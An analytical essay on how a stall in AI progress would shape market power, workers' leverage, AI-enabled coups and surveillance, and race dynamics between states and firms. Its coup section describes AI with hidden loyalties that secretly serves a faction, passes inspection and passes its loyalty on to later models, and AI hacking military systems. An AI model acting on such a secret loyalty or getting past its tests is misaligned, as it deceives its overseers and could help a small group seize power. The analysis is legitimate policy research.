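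Chips also age much faster than railway track. If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, the same money will buy about 11 times as much compute in six years, so chips bought cheaply from a bankrupt rival lose most of their value within a few years. A data centre's site and electricity supply last longer. Akimitsu reports that a new US power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid, so a data centre that already has power is attractive even if its chips are old.

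The largest companies could also suffer. According to 金融界, analysts at Citadel Securities warned clients of this risk because the technology giants back many AI projects with their own balance sheets. Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments for a data centre campus built for OpenAI, one of its customers. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia might have to. A severe enough crash could leave the giants short of cash when assets were cheapest, though they would probably still be better off than anyone who had to borrow at 16%.

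### What gives an advantage when models are alike

While models are improving, a start-up can win customers from a much larger company by offering a better model. After a stall, the start-up has to compete on other things, most of which the larger company already has.

Data centres matter most if compute is a large part of what an AI service costs. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a small rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If compute makes up 60% of the cost of an AI service, a 10% rise in chip rents raises the total by 6%. Where everyone sells at cost, that is enough to ruin a company that rents its chips from a competitor. Korinek and Vipra feared in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" OpenAI once Microsoft had its own models. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave,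 but investors worry about both companies' debts, and if they failed OpenAI would have fewer alternatives. The AI Now Institute adds that the big cloud companies are rich enough to absorb short-term losses while they try out different uses of AI.

Habit and default placement also favour established companies. Google and Microsoft have built AI into Gmail and Office, so many people get an assistant without looking for one. They might pay for a second assistant, but probably only if it is clearly better. In late 2024, OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than rivals with similar models, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its early start. They add that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to several services.

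Data has a more mixed effect on competition. Google, Meta and xAI train models on material from their own platforms, while developers without such platforms are losing access to the open web. One study cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Large developers also learn from their users, but this isn't the main reason their models improve. A smaller rival can catch up if extra data soon stops being useful.

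Much of the most valuable data belongs to companies that don't develop AI. A hospital has records of how it treated its patients, and a manufacturer has years of data on its machines. Either could download an open-weight model and use it to build a specialised system without handing its data to a large AI company. A stall makes this more worthwhile, because the system won't be obsolete a few months later.

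Google would probably be the best placed of the current leaders. It owns the most AI compute, designs its own chips, trains frontier models and already reaches people through search and email. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more vulnerable because they attracted most of their customers with better models and rent most of their hardware. OpenAI's user base of around a billion people would protect it for a time.

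### If the stall ends suddenly

A stall may also end, perhaps because someone invents a new method. Leicht argues that progress could then be explosive, because chips, energy and skilled people would have accumulated in the meantime. In his example, if developers had first built today's kind of language model when compute was already 100 times cheaper, they could have scaled it up much faster, and society would have had less time to respond.

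How many chips would accumulate during a stall depends on why progress stopped. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's figures put growth in the latest year at 2.6-fold, so over 60% of all AI compute was less than a year old. Suppose a stall lasts three years and nobody scraps any chips. If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, the rate Josh You gives in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, total compute would grow about 16-fold. If spending stays flat and chips improve 1.5-fold a year, it would grow about 5.4-fold. If spending halves immediately and chips improve at that same rate, it would still triple.

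If AI hit a technical ceiling while it was still popular and profitable, far more hardware would therefore be available for a new method than after a financial crash. Fewer companies might own the hardware after a crash, though.

The owners could also divert chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the top frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. One million H100 chips can support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If Google or Microsoft learned of a promising method, it could move chips to its own researchers as rental contracts ended. A start-up that invented the method would have to rent chips from these companies, find another supplier or sell itself.

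Rivals that understood the method and owned enough chips could follow quickly, so a sudden end to the stall would probably preserve some competition among the largest chip owners, but everyone else would fall behind. The large owners would also have an advantage in selling the new AI. Leicht expects people to adopt new AI faster after a plateau, because they are used to the technology and have already connected it to their work, and a company that supplies the old model can replace it with the new one.

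This advantage would be much smaller if the new method needed little compute or a different kind of chip. Many developers could then use it, and some of the accumulated hardware would be useless. The last two big changes in AI, larger language models and reinforcement learning, both favored developers with more chips. That is some reason to expect the next one will too, but two cases are weak evidence.

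### How the cause and length of a stall matter

A stall is most likely to spread market power among more companies if a technical limit causes it while AI companies are still earning enough to pay their debts. Competitors behind the frontier then have time to catch up, and software keeps getting cheaper to run. Open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier, would make it hard for anyone to raise prices, because customers could rent chips and run a free model instead. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after a crash as "stranded assets". If their developers went bankrupt, everyone who had downloaded the models could keep using them.

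A financial crash is more likely to concentrate market power because it removes the weakest owners before costs have fallen far enough for newcomers to replace them. If a market went from ten equal-sized developers to four, also of equal size, the concentration index would rise from 1,000 to 2,500, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Free models could still keep prices low, but only if customers had somewhere to run them. Competition between data centres might therefore matter more than the number of companies that train models.

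The length of the stall also matters. A short stall leaves today's owners with most of the useful chips, which benefits them if progress resumes. During a longer stall, those chips lose their value. After ten years of hardware improvements alone, a newcomer could match $10 billion worth of today's chips for about $170 million, if the few companies that make the chips were willing to sell.

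## How capable AI must be before those in power no longer need other people

Cheap AI can spread power among companies and still weaken everyone who works for a living. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people out of self-interest, both because people bring in taxes and profits and because they can threaten or remove those in charge. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, the economic reason would disappear, and AI might also help rulers deal with the threat.

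*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how states depend on their citizens to keep the economy going, pay taxes, apply the laws as officials, and enforce them as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of why governments built schools and extended political rights, since educated workers and motivated soldiers made states stronger. Even a dictator relies on police officers who could refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

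People can lose this influence without anyone planning it. In their account, a company that insists on human workers loses out to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and administrators falls behind its rivals.

The argument fails if any of its assumptions is wrong. Rulers might keep treating people well because of law, habit or conviction, whether or not they benefit from it. AI might leave people enough important work to keep their leverage. Or people might use the leverage they still have to stop the change.

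### What oil states show about rulers who don't need taxpayers

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources, have less need of taxpayers, and many, though not all, neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Yet child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

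The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still spend money on them to keep them from revolting.

The share of revenue from resources doesn't determine how a state's citizens fare either. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining. Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

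Good institutions can therefore outlast a government's need for taxpayers, at least for some decades. This is only weak reassurance about AI, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace them too. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to educate workers and develop other industries.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue. That share would have to grow to more than two and a half times its size to match the share Norway gets from oil, so rich countries were still far from relying on their AI companies for revenue.

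### Whether people would let it happen

The August 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society losing power with hardly any resistance. Every feedback loop in their account makes things worse, but people have often fought back in the past. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in its industry and demanded protective rules. The professionals AI threatens may also organise better than weavers did.

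According to the critique, the effects are also likely to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might cushion job losses that would cause a political crisis elsewhere.

These are good objections to the idea that people will inevitably lose their influence, but they don't show that the danger is small. Even by the critique's account, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist, which is also when the harm is hardest to see.

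Another common reply is that people will always want human teachers, nurses or priests. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers won't matter if governments lose their reason to fund schools. That conclusion seems hasty. Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people partly because they vote, even though most will never work again. Voters can evidently influence governments without working, although so far only in countries whose governments also depend on people who work. 80,000 Hours adds that AI might give voters more power by making it easier to combine many people's preferences into decisions and to see what governments are doing.

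### Why automation can raise wages before it destroys them

How much work AI must take over before people lose their economic leverage depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all work as small tasks that production needs in combination, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. People can do all of these tasks, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises as technology improves.

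Automation pushes wages both up and down. When machines take over some tasks, output grows and the tasks left to people limit how much more can be produced, so workers become more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. The growth in output has the larger effect at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. A worker's wage is higher than the cost of hiring a machine as long as Φ is below K/(K + L). Above that threshold, the two are equal. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten machines per worker, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Tasks in this example are very poor substitutes for each other, and below the threshold the wage is (Y/ℓ)^5, where Y is output and ℓ is the labour available for each task that machines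 can't do. The paper's equations give the following values.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold until machines can do 82% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Someone who looked only at wages at the 80% mark would conclude that automation was good for workers. Output never falls, so the economy as a whole would look healthy even as wages collapsed.

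The table keeps the number of machines fixed. If owners build more, workers stay scarce for longer, and with 100 machines per worker the threshold is 99%. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages may fall if automation moves too quickly, even if machines can never do everything.

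A stall in AI progress gives investment time to catch up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation that leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse at first, then recover as owners build more machines and labour becomes scarce again. If AI stopped improving after such a burst, workers might have some bad years and then regain much of what they had lost. If it stopped only after machines could do every task, no amount of investment would bring wages back. People could then keep wages up only by reserving enough jobs for themselves, such as judge and priest.

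Wages are an imperfect guide to bargaining power, because a wage reflects what one more worker adds, while the force of a strike depends on how much output is lost when many people stop at once. Suppose machines in the same example could do 99% of tasks. About a tenth of the workers could then do the remaining 1%. If the other nine tenths went on strike, output would fall by only 8%, but if everyone did, production would stop. The tenth doing the remaining tasks would have great leverage if they acted together, and a ruler could keep the economy running by looking after them alone.

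The model leaves out things that matter for power. In its basic form, it treats workers as interchangeable, and it assumes a single representative household owns all the machines, so it can't show who becomes poor when wages fall.

### What employment data show in 2026

Employment figures from 2026 show no collapse, but young people seem to be finding it harder to get hired in the jobs most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed US payroll data up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable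 gap, and base pay hardly responded.

The details suggest that AI caused at least part of the gap. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and allowed for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use. National surveys also show smaller gaps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't think their data can establish how much of the gap AI caused.

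French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Firms that use AI intensively still had about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs.

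A Statistics Canada study, however, concluded that AI isn't necessarily to blame for young people's difficulties finding work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The news site Head Topics reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market is weak in general.

Norway is a good place to look for early effects, because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15%. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable. If AI alone explained the American gap, a similar gap would probably have appeared in Norway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026),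 the French Treasury (DG Trésor) still considers the net effect on employment uncertain.

The studies suggest that workers as a whole have kept nearly all of their economic leverage. They don't show how close the economy is to a threshold, since wages in Korinek and Suh's example are still near their peak shortly before they collapse. The American and French changes have come mainly through hiring. People a company never hired can't strike against it, so workers in an occupation could lose bargaining power without the mass layoffs that usually provoke resistance.

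### How AI could help a small group take power by force

A ruler who still needs workers can also take power by forcing them to obey. In that case, AI must be capable enough to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's study of AI-enabled coups (2025) describes three routes: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

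A leader with openly loyal military AI would not need to persuade soldiers to join a coup, and the AI might not have to replace a whole army. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. An AI force of that size might be enough if the remaining soldiers stayed in their barracks, but it would have to be much larger if they fought back. After the coup, the new ruler would still have to govern, so loyal AI in government offices would matter as much as loyal AI in the army.

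An AI with a hidden loyalty would act like a human spy, behaving normally while secretly serving a company's leaders, a faction or a foreign state. If it also helped to build the next generation of AI, it could pass its loyalty on, until secretly loyal systems were running parts of the government and the military. Tests might fail to detect the loyalty, especially if the company that built the AI was far ahead and nobody outside it had equally good systems for inspecting the AI. 80,000 Hours says such loyalties may become possible as AI advances.

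Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so they have a mild form of exclusive access. This access becomes dangerous when the unreleased system can do something others can't defend against. For example, a group with a strong advantage in hacking might break into many military AI systems at once and disable them or turn them against the government. It is much more speculative that a group with a much larger advantage might use superhuman planning and persuasion to get others to hand over power, or secretly build its own army.

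A coup that relies on AI faces strong obstacles. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces have good reasons to test autonomous weapons carefully and divide control over them, though 80,000 Hours worries that competition between great powers could lead governments to skip these precautions. Such a coup also requires the armed forces to have put AI in charge of weapons, and a government can refuse to do that however capable AI becomes.

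### Why surveillance and censorship need much less

Watching people is far easier for AI than replacing them. Software that sorts messages or recognises faces doesn't have to plan or finish long projects, because police officers can follow up whatever it flags. It can still save a government a lot of labour. Suppose each person in a country of 100 million sends and receives 2,000 words a day. A human reader who managed 250 words a minute could follow 60 people in an eight-hour day, so the government would need almost 1.7 million readers. Software that cost a dollar per million words could read everything for about $73 million a year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year during a stall, the same work would cost about $1.1 million a year three years later.

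Mistakes limit the usefulness of mass surveillance more for some governments than for others. If software monitoring 100 million people wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each day, police would get 100,000 false alarms. That would overwhelm a government that has to justify each arrest in court, but a government that mainly wants to frighten people could tolerate it.

The best-known empirical study, *AI-tocracy* (2023) by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and that the additional purchases reduced later unrest. These purchases date from the 2010s, so facial recognition was helping an authoritarian state control its people years before today's language models existed.

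Language models extend the same methods to text. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently based in China, whose users were getting help with a tool for monitoring social media for protests against China's government. The tool seemed to run on an open-weight model from Meta, so its developers probably didn't need access to the most advanced models. OpenAI couldn't tell how well the tool worked or how widely it was used.

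Models can also censor by refusing to answer. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites 2025 tests in which some Chinese models declined politically sensitive questions, in keeping with China's binding rules for generative AI. As more people ask AI for information instead of searching for it themselves, whoever sets these rules gains influence over what those people learn.

Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict and shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government. Nobody has shown that AI can do this reliably. But even partial success would make rulers less afraid of revolt, and that fear seems to be why Oman's rulers built a welfare state. People in an autocracy might therefore lose the ability to threaten the government long before it stopped needing their work.

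Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order of AI's effects matters because early effects change who has power and what tools they have when later effects arrive. If AI threatens jobs before surveillance spreads, people could still strike, protest and vote for protection, but they will find it harder to organise if surveillance comes first.

### Which routes a stall would block

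The table lists the routes roughly from the least AI capability needed to the most. The order is uncertain, particularly in the middle, because nobody has measured most of these thresholds and the routes need different kinds of ability.

| Route to greater control | What AI must be able to do | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Recognise forbidden subjects and refuse or delete them | Yes |
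| Mass surveillance | Recognise faces and sort messages well enough for police to follow up | Yes |
| Preventing revolts | Predict who will organise unrest, accurately enough to stop it in advance | Disputed |
| Replacing most officials | Carry out long administrative jobs with little checking | Disputed |
| Disabling an army by hacking | Break into many defended military systems at once | Disputed |
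| Hidden loyalties | Serve one group secretly, pass tests and influence later models | Disputed |
| A coup with openly loyal AI | Replace enough soldiers to seize a capital while other troops stand aside | No |
| Making most workers unnecessary | Do nearly all tasks, including physical ones | No |
| Overpowering a state through superior intelligence | Plan and persuade far better than any government | No |

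A stall protects people only against routes that need more capability than AI has when progress stops. A stall in late 2026 would probably block the routes in the last three rows. It would not stop censorship and surveillance, which could keep getting cheaper and spreading to governments that can't yet afford them or don't know how to run them.

The evidence on the disputed rows is mixed. AI has succeeded at week-long software tasks, which suggests that it could do much of what officials do. But it still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and a tax office can't easily check every decision. AI has also found flaws in Linux, but taking over an army's systems would be harder because an attacker would have to break into many of them before anyone reacted, and much military software isn't public.

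Hidden loyalties are the hardest to judge because a successful one would go unnoticed. A crude version, in which a model favours its owner's interests in some of its advice, is possible with today's technology, but one that survived careful inspection and carried over into later models would need much more advanced technology.

Even if AI stops improving, wider adoption can still reduce how many people those in power need. If today's AI is already good enough to replace many officials, a government could spend a ten-year stall replacing them and end up depending on far fewer people. But parliaments, courts and unions would also have those ten years to notice and object, much longer than they would have if progress continued.

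Routes that depend on exclusive access require a lead over everyone else. A hacking system that could disable an army today would be much less useful once the army's defenders had an equally good one. If AI progress stalled for longer than followers need to catch up, this route would therefore weaken, even if AI had already passed the threshold. The stall wouldn't weaken a ruler who controls an obedient AI army or watches everyone's messages, since neither requires better AI than other countries have. The ruler only has to stop people at home from using AI in the same way against the government.

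## How the pace of progress affects agreements between states and between companies

Rivals could avoid some of these outcomes by agreeing on limits. Two governments might promise not to train models above a certain size, or competing companies might all promise to slow down. Each side would worry that the other was secretly breaking its promise, and would have more reason to worry if progress were so fast that a few months of secret work could win a large lead. The pace of progress also affects how much danger the rivals share, which is their main reason to agree.

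### How repetition can sustain restraint

Suppose two rivals choose between restraint and racing in every round of a long game. Each gets 3 points a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets W points, where W is more than 3, and the other gets nothing. A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3.

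If the game has many rounds, each side can punish the other for breaking the agreement. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, after which both race forever, and each values the next round at a fraction δ of the current one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it earns W points once and 1 point in every later round, for a value of W + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if δ is at least (W − 3)/(W − 1).

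That fraction is one third if W is 4, so even fairly impatient rivals can keep the agreement, but it rises to three quarters if W is 9. Faster progress raises W because the same few months of secret work produce a larger capability gap.

All this assumes that the victim of a betrayal can retaliate. If one win is decisive, the winner gets W in every later round and never faces punishment, so no weight on the future, δ, is high enough to sustain restraint. Even a chance of a decisive win makes restraint harder to sustain. If racing alone has a probability d of producing one, δ must be at least (W − 3)/((W − 1)(1 − d)). Restraint therefore becomes impossible once d reaches one quarter if W is 9, or two thirds if W is 4.

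A long stall makes a decisive win less likely and reduces the gain from racing alone. But it also makes mutual racing less harmful, so rivals have less reason to negotiate and less ability to punish each other for cheating. Suppose mutual restraint yields 3, racing alone 3.5, and mutual racing 2.9. A cheat gains 0.5 once, and punishment lowers its payoff by only 0.1 per round. Restraint then requires a discount factor δ of at least 5/6, higher than in the example with W at 9. Such an agreement would be fragile, though its collapse would do little harm.

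### How shared danger changes the incentives

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add the danger of the technology itself. They consider two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people at most or all economically or militarily important tasks. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. Either can accelerate by neglecting safety, but if one of them does, both lose c. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

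Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so accelerating alone gains a country 12 before subtracting the cost, c. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 20, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear the cost anyway and may as well improve its odds. Easier copying also makes mutual caution easier to sustain. If it raises B to 70, accelerating alone gains only 6, which is less than c even when c is 10.

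The expected arrival date of AGI also matters. In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose c is only 2 and each country picks one policy and sticks to it. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable only if it earns a country over 10 points more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, the difference has to be only about 1.1 points. When countries can also punish each other and AGI is unlikely enough in any one round, mutual caution only has to earn more than mutual acceleration. A stall would therefore make restraint easier in this model, provided both governments believed it was real.

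The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* examines whether the danger is great enough to change the incentives. It compares the benefit of winning a race to superintelligence with the harm of losing control of the superintelligence. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, racing while the other side holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 10%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. Above the threshold, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so an agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion and call the race a trust dilemma.

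People who expect a race usually argue that such a deal would be unstable. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and the prize too great. One commenter noted that a leader who hoped to live indefinitely thanks to AI might value winning very highly. Much depends on what leaders believe, since a 10% threshold is of little use if one government puts the danger at 30% and the other at 1%.

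Continued progress increases both the rewards of leading in AI and the danger, so it could make agreement easier if governments feared the danger more than they wanted the rewards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something like this in a model of two firms. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the firms' AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms always race when the danger is low, but when it is high they slow down to let safety research catch up, even if no government forces them to. At levels of danger in between, both racing and slowing down are stable, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

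Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about cooperation between the United States and China. In Root's simplest model, cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse when added to the model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

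Repetition makes things worse here, which is surprising because it sustains restraint in the textbook game. One possible explanation is that winning one round may improve the odds of winning the next. The textbook game starts every round from the same position, so it poorly describes a race in which better AI helps build better AI.

### How information and the number of rivals affect risk-taking

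*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. With a maximum capability of 2, the paper's equations give the following probabilities of disaster.

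| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column. A team that cuts corners suffers the consequences only if it wins, and with five teams it usually loses. Information increases the danger because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take more risk too. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

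A stall spreads capability by letting more developers catch up with the leader, but these results suggest that this may not improve safety. If a new method then restarted the race for a decisive prize, more teams would be competing with less distance between them, and the model predicts that they would cut more corners.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't react, so information only helps them decide when to gamble, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can respond to a betrayal. Information therefore makes rivals less safe if they can't respond to each other, but rivals with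 an agreement need it to check that the other side is complying.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which human players' choices depended on their place in the race and on what their opponent did. This gives some support to the idea that position matters, but the findings come from exploratory analysis. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment lacked the shared danger that would make an agreement worthwhile.

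Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months. A common limit on how much compute each may spend on research, chosen to suit all three, would stretch this to 69 months. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, so risk falls much less than if all three followed it. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and aren't a forecast.

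Most of the pressure to race in this model comes from the contest for commercial leadership. When Gan removes the contest but keeps the shared danger, over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace on their own if each had to publish every discovery immediately, since nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and selectively, but the result suggests easy copying reduces the reward for racing between companies as well as between countries.

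On 29 September 2026, the chip company Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace because each company still gains as much from speeding up, although the audits could make each step safer.

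### Eight possible worlds

Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which of these games they are in. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, proposed a way to do this in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 (also available from Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The answers produce eight combinations.

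| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, manage shared risks with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure the lead, slow down for safety if necessary, give allies access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, strengthen defences, keep AI from terrorists and rogue states |
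| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, adopt AI quickly, keep export controls |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Spread the gains at home, export safe systems selectively |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Finance American systems abroad, share safe versions openly |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

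In the four fast worlds, Sullivan and Feldman worry about who develops frontier AI, who can steal it and whether anyone can control it. In the four plateau worlds, they care more about who uses AI and whose systems other countries buy. The risks they emphasise shift from loss of control to misuse in hacking, biology and war. Export controls are essential in World 1 but may do harm in World 7, where China could copy American technology anyway and the controls would hinder American sales.

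For the worlds where AI progresses quickly, Sullivan and Feldman discuss an agreement between the United States and China to hold back. In World 1 they think it is plausible but fragile, because each side would gain so much by breaking it. In World 3 it would still be hard to enforce, but they expect the danger of AI spreading to everyone to make both governments more willing. In World 2 the United States could slow down alone. They suggest no similar agreement for a plateau. This fits the repeated game, where a stall lowers both the temptation to cheat and the urgency of reaching an agreement.

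The three questions aren't independent, as Sullivan and Feldman partly acknowledge. They expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so World 2 could turn into World 1 just when an American government had got used to having time. Copying is also hard to classify as easy or hard at present, because Chinese developers match American models within months but China has far fewer chips to run them on.

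### Whether a faster race could be more stable

Amadori and colleagues argued in 2025 that a world of continued progress is easier to predict than a plateau, because if AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, access to the best AI decides nearly everything else. Without an international agreement, they expect the superpowers to run state-backed races to superintelligence that end in one of three ways: one country dominates all the others, somebody loses control of the AI, or a country that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

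The prospect of permanent dominance by one state also creates a risk of war. A government that can see it will permanently lose the AI race does better to attack early than to wait. Progress is therefore dangerous when the leader's research is predictable or easy to observe, because its rivals can tell when they are running out of time.

If progress stops before AI can automate its own research, no single factor settles the outcome, and Amadori and colleagues model this case in less detail. They mention weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, concentration of power through automation, and mass manipulation by persuasive AI. It is reasonable to treat this case as harder to predict, but that depends on the claim that one factor would decide everything in the fast case. If factories, nuclear weapons or alliances still mattered a lot, the fast case would be hard to predict too.

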